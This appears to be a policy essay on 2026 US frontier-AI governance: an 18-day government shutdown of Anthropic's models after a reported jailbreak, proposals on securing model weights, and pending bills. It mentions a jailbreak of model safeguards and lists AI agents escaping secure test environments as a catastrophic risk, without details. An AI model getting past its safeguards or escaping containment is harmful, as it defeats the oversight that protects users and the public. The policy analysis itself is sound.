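Anthropic went to court over the blacklisting. While the case continued, Amodei met White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in April. Gold and Treene of CNN reported that the White House called the meeting "productive and constructive." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Treasury and other agencies were interested in getting access to Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding software flaws, which the company had released only to selected organizations.

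The government and the lab therefore depended on each other. A lab with a model that the government badly wants can refuse its demands and survive, at least for a while, but a smaller lab without such a model might have had to give in.

### The June 2026 shutdown

In early June Anthropic released Mythos 5, available only to organizations it had vetted, and Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. When Fable flagged a request as suspicious, it passed the request to an older, weaker model. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* (2026) reported that these safeguards also blocked some normal requests.

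Then security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak, a way to get past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Bessent about it. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors but also, as Rasser points out, a competitor.

Within about 24 hours, on June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a license to provide either model to any "foreign person," including its own foreign employees. The government cited national security, but Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company also disputed that the technique was dangerous, saying rival models could do the same things, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026).

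The order didn't forbid Americans from using the models, but Anthropic didn't know which of its customers were foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone.

On June 23 a customer, Legion LegalTech, filed the first lawsuit against the directive, saying that losing access was eroding its viability. Meanwhile Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, the software that screens out dangerous requests, to the administration in what Leicht's *Locked Down* calls "agonising rounds of negotiation." The administration was eventually satisfied, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on June 30. By Rasser's count, the models had been unavailable for 18 days.

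The episode concerned access to the models, not protection of their weights. A customer who uses a jailbreak sends questions to a model on Anthropic's servers and has no access to the weights. Anthropic could have met every SL5 requirement for storing weights and still released a model with weak safeguards. Nothing in the reported reasons suggests that anyone had stolen the weights or that Anthropic guarded them badly.

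The order barred foreign employees from the models overnight, and a rule requiring American citizenship or security clearances would bar them permanently. To avoid the loss of foreign researchers that Brundage warned about, a security mandate should restrict access to the weights rather than use of the model, since far fewer people need access to the weights.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rules, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But according to a *Harvard Law Review* analysis cited by Rasser, the software never leaves the country when a foreign national sends a question to a model on an American server. Legion argued that no other law authorized the order either. One emergency-powers law excludes "informational materials," and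 the Supreme Court had ruled in a February tariff case that a president needs clear authority from Congress for such major decisions.

These objections would protect a lab less if the government restricted the export of weights. A company that copies its weights to a data center abroad is sending something out of the country, so the government's authority over that transfer is clearer than its authority over foreign users' access to a chatbot.

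### How opponents of regulation reacted

Three days after the shutdown, Techdirt editor Mike Masnick accused investors of hypocrisy. He wrote that many had supported Trump partly because they thought Biden's executive order threatened AI. Now that Trump had done what they feared from Biden, he wrote, some were defending him and others were "conspicuously quiet." In a second article, he argued that Andreessen and Horowitz had cared about access to the president rather than policy. They had complained in 2024 that Biden wouldn't meet them, and described a three-hour dinner with Trump.

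Masnick's charge fits some of Andreessen's earlier statements. On Rogan's podcast, Andreessen condemned the government for pressing banks to close technology founders' accounts. "There's no rules. There's no court," he said, and asked who a founder could appeal to. Anthropic could have made a similar complaint in June, when it received a sudden order with little explanation.

Horowitz might have a defense in his July 2024 statement that the government should regulate AI when things start to happen that require it, rather than in anticipation of imagined dangers. A jailbreak of a powerful hacking tool is at least a real event. But his principle covers when the government should act, not how, and it doesn't justify leaving out the evidence.

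The charge of silence doesn't apply to everyone on the free-market side. Sacks had fought an early version of the administration's order on AI and cybersecurity, though by Leicht's account he won only a short delay and a shorter review period. Cato criticized the June directive. In October, Juan Londoño went further in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londoño, 2026), arguing that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits. He considers guardrails on government as urgent as those on AI companies because the lack of clear rules endangers constitutionally protected expression.

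The free-speech argument is much stronger against regulation of speech than against security requirements. An official who can punish a company for what its model says, or for criticizing the Pentagon, threatens expression directly. A duty to keep weights on a guarded server doesn't restrict what the model says or who may use it. It would affect expression mainly if it prevented developers from publishing their weights, or if officials enforced it selectively against companies they disliked.

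The investors' inconsistency is evidence about their motives, but it doesn't refute their argument. The June order supports their fear that officials who invoke national security will act arbitrarily, even though the investors had helped put these particular officials in power.

### What the shutdown shows

In June, an administration that said it opposed AI regulation took two leading models off the market within a day of hearing about a problem, using a law that Congress hadn't written for chatbots. Opponents of mandates can argue that officials who did this with doubtful legal authority would do more if a mandate gave them clear authority.

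Martijn Rasser, a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security group, draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that the government improvised because it had no trusted way to check Amazon's claim and no option between doing nothing and cutting off the models. In his view, regulatory capture had already happened, because a competitor's private report led to a government order without independent checks or a public record.

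In June the government exercised state control by deciding what Anthropic could sell. If Amazon's report was self-interested, this was also a case of capture, because one company steered the government against another. A law that addressed only industry influence would still let officials retaliate for their own reasons. Rasser acknowledges that an observer could suspect personal animosity after the Pentagon dispute, though he says his argument doesn't depend on it.

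Rasser wants Congress to create an independent agency to review powerful models for up to 30 days before release. In an emergency, the agency could examine a specific claim within 72 hours and issue a temporary order, followed by independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. He thinks 72 hours would be enough because the agency would already know the model from its earlier review. The remedy would depend on the danger, so the agency might require a fix and closer monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, while an acute threat could justify an emergency order.

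Under this plan, Fable would probably have stayed available while Anthropic fixed a narrow flaw. The plan's advantages would be milder remedies and stated reasons rather than speed, because a temporary order could last longer than the actual 18-day shutdown.

The plan would also give the government more power over releases than a security mandate requires. Rasser says the 30-day review would add little delay because it would run alongside tests that labs already do. If it did delay a release by a month, customers would lose a seventh to a quarter of the four to seven months that the best American models stay ahead of open ones. The lab could still use the new model internally during the delay.

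Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, is less confident that any formal process would stay within its limits. In *Locked Down* he describes a gradual slide toward state control that begins without any law. Officials say they want to be involved, and labs comply, partly because they fear something worse and partly because their own models alarm them. He says the administration stopped Anthropic from widening access to Mythos under a program called Glasswing, and told OpenAI to delay releasing its 5.6 models.

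In the next stage, the National Security Agency sees each new model before the public does. Leicht expects its officials to realize then that they can intervene. They could delay a release without banning it, by running the tests slowly and returning calls on Monday instead of Friday. Later still, a president could use existing export laws and the Defense Production Act to turn a private lab into something close to a government body, much as Andreessen imagined in his satirical call to nationalize OpenAI.

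Leicht connects this slide to theft. He expects officials to ask whether somebody could steal a model from a company's "janky data centres," and to find the company's answer unsatisfying. A lab can honestly say only that theft is unlikely, but an intelligence official may want a guarantee. In his scenario, each incident then brings a new restriction, which officials soften after protests but never entirely remove.

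The evidence for this ratchet is mixed. The government lifted the June restriction on Fable, and the White House resumed friendly talks with Anthropic within two months of the blacklisting. But OpenAI and Anthropic both later let the government see models before release, and Leicht thinks no sensible developer will again release a frontier model without asking the government. A better test would be whether a lab could release a model without retaliation when officials object but have no legal order against it.

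History also gives examples on both sides. Leicht cites missiles, surveillance technology and supercomputers as technologies that states brought under their control. He concedes that governments failed to control strong encryption in the 1990s, but he thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large data centers and scarce chips. Rasser says FedRAMP, the program that certifies cloud services for federal use, helped agencies adopt the technology faster. FedRAMP is also evidence that security inspections don't always lead to control, since it hasn't given officials a veto over what cloud companies sell to everyone else. However, few officials think of ordinary cloud services as weapons, and FedRAMP applies only to companies that want to sell to the government.

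The events of 2026 can't settle which reading is right, because there was no security mandate to test. They do show that the government can get involved without one. The Pentagon used its power as a customer, the Commerce Department used export controls, and other officials made requests. Opponents could still be right that a mandate would make things worse, if it gave officials another way to apply pressure without removing any existing ones.

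### Limits on official power

The writers who want a law and those who distrust one propose limits that would make different abuses harder.

| Proposed limit | Who proposes it | Abuse it would make harder |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings, deadlines and court review | Rasser | Restricting a company without giving reasons |
| Remedies in proportion to the danger | Rasser | Shutting down a whole product over a narrow flaw |
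| Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, and funding from Congress rather than industry | Rasser | Pressure from the White House or from large labs |
| A role for civilian agencies and outside evaluators | Leicht | Intelligence agencies claiming that only they can judge the risk |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Leicht | Hiding misconduct behind secrecy |
| Clear limits on sanctions against AI companies | Londoño | Punishing a company for protected expression |

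Rasser's safeguards would adapt well to a security mandate. An inspector who found a weakness would have to describe it in writing, give the lab time to fix it, and prove the case in court before imposing a serious penalty. A lab could challenge an order based partly on secret evidence if judges could see that evidence and the agency had to publish an unclassified summary.

An agency's formal independence may not mean much in practice. Rasser would build on the Commerce Department's AI testing center, but he agrees with critics that it is currently too exposed to politics. He says it had only about 30 staff and $30 million in total funding since 2024, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked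 to report informally to a White House office. Fixed terms would make it easier for the agency's leaders to refuse such a request, but a president might still influence them informally.

Leicht would spread power among more institutions. He supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would give independent evaluators a formal role, and he thinks good private evaluators would weaken the claim that only intelligence agencies have the necessary expertise. He also favors the approach of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after an accident but doesn't regulate airlines. A similar body could investigate a theft of model weights without any say over what the lab builds next.

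Outside evaluators would be most useful for testing a lab's ordinary defenses. They would be less able to judge whether the lab could resist a secret method that only a foreign intelligence service uses. An intelligence agency could test for that and report the weaknesses, while a civilian agency decided whether the lab had broken the law and what the penalty should be.

Leicht thinks Congress should pass an imperfect law soon rather than wait for a better one. He points to the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the September 11 attacks and which expanded executive power. A theft of frontier weights could cause a similar rush, and lawmakers writing a security mandate in the weeks afterward would probably pay less attention to appeals and expiry dates.

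The free-market alternative is to give the government no new power. The James Madison Institute would have labs voluntarily share models with the testing center a few weeks before release. This avoids a legal choke point, but under a voluntary arrangement no court can overrule an unreasonable request and no rule requires officials to explain it. OpenAI made its "many changes" in talks that no law required. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported that the White House invited labs to review a voluntary framework in August and then declined to publish it. That framework has the same problem.

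A new law wouldn't limit officials much if they could use other powers to avoid its restrictions. Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* therefore argues that export orders should meet the same standards as other AI rules. A security mandate could let inspectors examine how a lab protects its weights but bar them from delaying a release or demanding changes to what a model says. But unless Congress also narrowed the export powers that Lutnick used in June, officials could still send a letter under those powers when the new law blocked them.

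## Arrangements between a mandate and no rule

Congress has options between ordering every frontier lab to meet a security standard and leaving them all alone. The government could demand strong security only from labs that sell to it, or let the industry write binding rules under supervision. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared such arrangements for RAND by studying how other American industries protect things that thieves or saboteurs might target.

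### Seven existing programs

| Program | What it protects | Who runs it | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical facility standards (CFATS) | Plants with high-risk chemicals | Department of Homeland Security | Officials left the cybersecurity guidance unrevised for more than a decade |
| Nuclear regulation | Power reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No company can operate a reactor without a license |
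| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | Defense Department | Small firms say it keeps them out of federal contracting |
| Defense contract clause (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Sensitive defense information on contractors' systems | Defense Department | Small firms make the same complaint |
| HIPAA | Patients' health records | Department of Health and Human Services | Investigative staff fell 30 percent from 2010 to 2023 while complaints rose |
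| Grid standards (NERC CIP) | The electricity grid | An industry body under a federal regulator | Some companies didn't fully follow the early voluntary standards, and Congress added penalties in 2005 |
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Card data | A card industry council | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses were certified |

The grid and card industries first wrote their own rules because one careless company could hurt all the others. Chemical and nuclear rules have a different origin. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and a disaster would hurt them more than it would hurt the plant's owner. If most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on outsiders, a frontier lab is more like a chemical plant than a shop that takes cards, and the success of the card industry's own rules is weak evidence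 that industry-written rules would work for AI.

Experience with earlier mandates gives opponents some support. A legislature can set a strict standard and then pay for too few inspectors, as happened with HIPAA. Under FedRAMP, the federal program for cloud services, approvals took so long that some agencies used uncertified services instead.

But the chemical program's legal authority expired in 2023, and the agency that ran it can no longer enforce the rules. This is a counterexample to the fear that governments never give up a power over industry. Across the programs, officials seldom used their harshest penalties and usually gave a company a plan and a deadline for fixing its weaknesses.

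Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on companies' actual security to say which program worked best. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, but few worked at AI labs at the time.

### RAND's four options

From these cases Mitch and colleagues developed four options for AI and rated each one. The ratings are the authors' judgments, not measurements.

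| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

Government-enforced standards would be a full security mandate. Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department with authority over developers of high-risk models, which it would identify by the computing power used in training. Each developer would submit a security plan, file quarterly risk reports, and undergo inspections and simulated attacks by government hackers. The institute could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security because it could set a standard meant to stop foreign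 states. That rating depends on the institute having enough skilled staff, which several of the older programs lacked.

Authorization for federal use would extend FedRAMP to AI. Labs would have to pass an outside audit to sell to federal agencies, with stricter requirements for more sensitive uses. A lab could avoid the cost by giving up federal customers, so the standard can't cost much more than those customers are worth.

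The invented example from the economics of theft shows how tight that limit is. A lab that bears $1 billion of the damage from a theft would choose to spend $124 million a year on security. Raising that to $400 million would cost it $276 million more and reduce its own expected loss by about $124 million, leaving it about $152 million a year worse off. If the lab keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit, it would need roughly $760 million a year in federal sales to make up that amount. A large lab might have that much federal business, but a new one probably wouldn't.

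This option also gives the government leverage as a customer, which the Pentagon used against Anthropic in early 2026. A company can leave a contract more easily than it can avoid a law, but only if officials don't punish it for leaving.

Under industry-led certification, a consortium of labs would set the standard, hire outside auditors and publish a registry of the companies that passed. The main penalty would be losing the certificate. Members would know what works in a real lab, but they would have little reason to adopt a standard that most of them would fail.

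Under the last option, the government would share intelligence about threats, help write technical standards, and give labs access to its hackers and staff-vetting programs, but labs would have no common standard to meet. This is close to what the R Street Institute wants. The government's help could show a lab that it had underestimated the threat, but it wouldn't give the lab any reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others.

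### A self-regulatory organization

In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a stronger version of industry rules, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, all of which must belong to it. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, requires most of its directors to come from outside the industry, and hears appeals.

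For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require companies above certain thresholds to join an industry body. Thomas suggests the Frontier Model Forum, which every major lab except xAI belonged to in April 2026. Each member would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Small rule changes would take effect at once unless the agency suspended them, and larger ones would take a few months. The body could fine a lab, suspend a model or, in extreme cases, bar a company from operating.

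Thomas focuses on dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and doesn't discuss protecting model weights. But the main argument also applies to the theft of weights. Labs cut corners because their rivals do, and a common rule would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Congress could also exempt the body from antitrust law, which might otherwise stop competitors from agreeing on common rules.

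Ending the race would solve only part of the problem. In the invented example, a lab spends $58 million on security when racing its rivals and would spend $124 million without the race. Suppose a theft from one lab would also cost the other members $1 billion in lost sales. The members would then want each lab to spend about $216 million, which would leave a 16 percent chance of theft. The best amount for the country is $607 million, which would leave a 7 percent chance. Unless the supervising agency required more, members acting in their common interest would still spend too little, because they would ignore most of the damage to everyone else.

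Thomas acknowledges the risk of regulatory capture but argues that every system faces it, including today's private lobbying, and that public rulemaking would at least make the influence visible. Thomas also thinks compliance costs would hardly protect incumbents when a frontier model already costs billions. The cost argument is persuasive for a $20 million security program but less so for a $400 million one.

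In security, though, capture is more likely to produce weak rules than high barriers. Labs at or just below SL3 share an interest in a standard that requires no more than SL3. The electric grid is a closer precedent than finance because its standards cover security, and a review found that the industry-written rules left out some recommended cybersecurity practices.

Finance has had its own failures. In the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994, researchers noticed that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting many stocks in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept their profit margins wide. The SEC responded by requiring more public representation on governing boards. Thomas's proposal would also create the permanent collaboration between companies and officials that worried Yandle most, and lab employees would sit on the committees that wrote the audit rules.

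The proposal is therefore open to the capture objection at least as much as it answers it. It does more to address the fear of state control, because officials would have to act through published rules and a board they didn't run. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by setting in law which attackers a lab must be able to stop and leaving only the methods to the industry body.

### The June 2026 executive order

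The Trump administration chose voluntary arrangements. Executive Order 14409, which the president signed on June 2, 2026, asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. Less than two weeks earlier, he had declined to sign a similar draft because he thought it might hold back innovation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine found only one substantive difference between the draft and the signed order, which cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30.

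Under the order, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models." A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure.

This access must be subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk" and intellectual-property protections, according to terms quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The terms address a risk the program creates, since every additional organization with access to an unreleased model gives a spy another target. They don't set a standard for how a lab guards the weights on its own servers.

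Section 3(c) says that nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. Free-market groups had wanted that assurance, but it covers only that section and doesn't stop officials from using other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's models. The Institute for Law & AI called the result a "de facto licensing regime." The clause also doesn't mention how companies store their weights, so it neither creates nor rules out a security mandate.

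*How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Federation of American Scientists, reports that some people in the industry called the order a sensible first attempt, while other critics called it toothless. Cato's Juan Londoño had objected to the change of direction before the president signed anything. In the May op-ed that accused the administration of panicking, he predicted that if it gave up its light-touch approach then, it would probably impose harsher rules once more powerful models arrived. The June 12 directive was certainly harsher, but it came sooner than he had predicted and responded to a jailbreak rather than a new advance in ability.

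Lawyers worried more about how officials would use the program. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials would use the review period to win concessions from developers, and noted that classified thresholds let the government widen its review without telling the public.

The White House then declined to publish the voluntary framework it had shown to labs in August. In a post quoted by the Cato Institute, Londoño argued that tests can't reassure people who don't know what the government is testing or what it found. Londoño also asked whether a lab that made a false safety claim could still be liable for the damage after the government had approved its model.

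That question would matter for theft too. A lab might later cite a secret review of its defenses in court as proof that it had taken reasonable care, and the victims would have trouble showing otherwise. There are good reasons to keep a lab's weaknesses secret, but they don't apply to the review's general criteria, deadlines or appeals process.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, five frontier model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed voluntary commitments at the White House. President Trump published them that day as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence." "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) described the commitments as voluntary safety standards.

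Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and "robust internal controls." Such controls could include limits on who can copy a model's weights, which an auditor could check. But neither headline commitment specifies an attacker that a lab must be able to stop. A lab could call its controls robust whether they were built to resist a lone hacker or a foreign intelligence agency. How much the accord protects weights depends on what the auditors examine.

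Londoño called the accord an "innovative solution" that could lead to a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered. This response was much warmer than the one to the August framework. Both arrangements were voluntary, though only the accord was public. Londoño wrote both of Cato's responses, so they may not represent free-market groups in general.

Two weeks before the signing, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for mandatory standards set by the government. The coalition, which also wanted mandatory audits, argued in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to." A company that breaks its commitments under the accord does not break the law by doing so.

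### Whether voluntary terms become binding

Ropes & Gray warned in June that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become standards that everyone has to meet. Liu describes how this happened with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, the kind of voluntary guidance that Thierer prefers to regulation.

NIST published the framework in 2014. Two years later, officials reorganized the yearly security audits of federal agencies around it. In 2017 a presidential order required agencies to use the framework and report on their progress within 90 days. An agency that did badly risked trouble with its technology budget. Contractors followed because they wanted federal business. Ohio, Utah and other states then gave companies a defense against lawsuits over data breaches if their security programs matched a recognized standard such as NIST's.

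The framework is still voluntary, however, for most private companies that operate critical infrastructure. It became binding where the government controlled budgets or bought the product. Liu contrasts it with President Obama's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles. The administration had no such leverage over companies like Facebook, and its 2015 draft law never found a sponsor in Congress.

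Liu wants voluntary AI rules to become law through federal purchasing. An opponent of mandates could read the same history as a warning. The states' approach could also make security rules less coercive, since it rewarded companies for meeting a standard instead of punishing those that didn't.

Voluntary AI commitments have moved toward being mandatory much faster than the NIST framework did. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By early December, the force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Because the government had shut down Anthropic's models in June, a company would find it hard to ignore a deadline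 from the country's intelligence chief, even one with no legal penalty.

Voluntary terms on audits and early access are therefore becoming binding in practice. The protection of weights shows much less sign of this, because neither the order nor the accord's headline commitments set a level that officials could start to enforce.

### The proposals in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI and a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. None had become law. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

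| Proposal | Who would check models | What is distinctive | Objection it does most to meet | Objection it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's revised version) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Rigid rules slow research | Companies would steer weak rules |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Approval required before release | Officials control releases informally, without a law | State control |
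| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside labs | Government-set standards and possible limits on the pace of development | Regulatory capture | State control and slower research |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and independent experts | Audit required before release | Secret standards | Delay and fixed costs |

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills and mention no specific duty to protect model weights from theft. Their comparison is short and could have left out a security clause, but the bills' main purpose is clearly to test what models do and stop dangerous releases.

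Some of the provisions could improve security indirectly. Government evaluators inside a lab under the SAFE AI Act might notice careless handling of weights, and the standards the act calls for could cover weight storage if the regulator chose. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. This liability would fit an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face better than a theft, after which a spy would misuse the model deliberately.

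Cantwell's framework has the same emphasis. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists the catastrophic risks that NIST's standards would have to address. The list includes AI agents escaping from secure test environments but doesn't mention break-ins by thieves. The framework addresses one complaint that Howard, Ball and ICLE share, because it would have separate standards for open-source models and aims to speed up their development in the United States.

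The FRONTIER Act was originally closer to what free-market groups want. Two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, introduced it with Trahan and others in July. It would have based developers' duties on their size and prevented a patchwork of state laws by setting uniform national rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version, like the other two bills, leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

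All three bills therefore fail Londoño's condition that a federal law replace state rules. The coalition that wrote to the Senate asked instead for a federal minimum that states could exceed. This dispute matters less for lab security than for other AI rules, because existing state laws let each company choose how well to protect its weights.

The SAFE AI Act gives opponents of state control the most to object to. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve, which goes far beyond anything needed to stop theft. Its timing is also awkward, because the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, while most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start. The draft has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy, which makes it the only one of the three bills with support from both parties.

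Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent dangerous releases. David Sacks attacked what appears to be the same draft, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Both critics could be right, since a law can apply to too many companies and require too little of the largest ones.

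A narrower law could cover only theft. Congress could say which attackers a lab must be able to stop, have private auditors check how it stores its weights, and give officials no say over what the lab releases. RAND's government-enforced option is the closest published design, but it includes the power to suspend a lab's operations. Replacing that power with fines would ease the fear of state control, though a rich lab might find it cheaper to pay the fines than to protect its weights.
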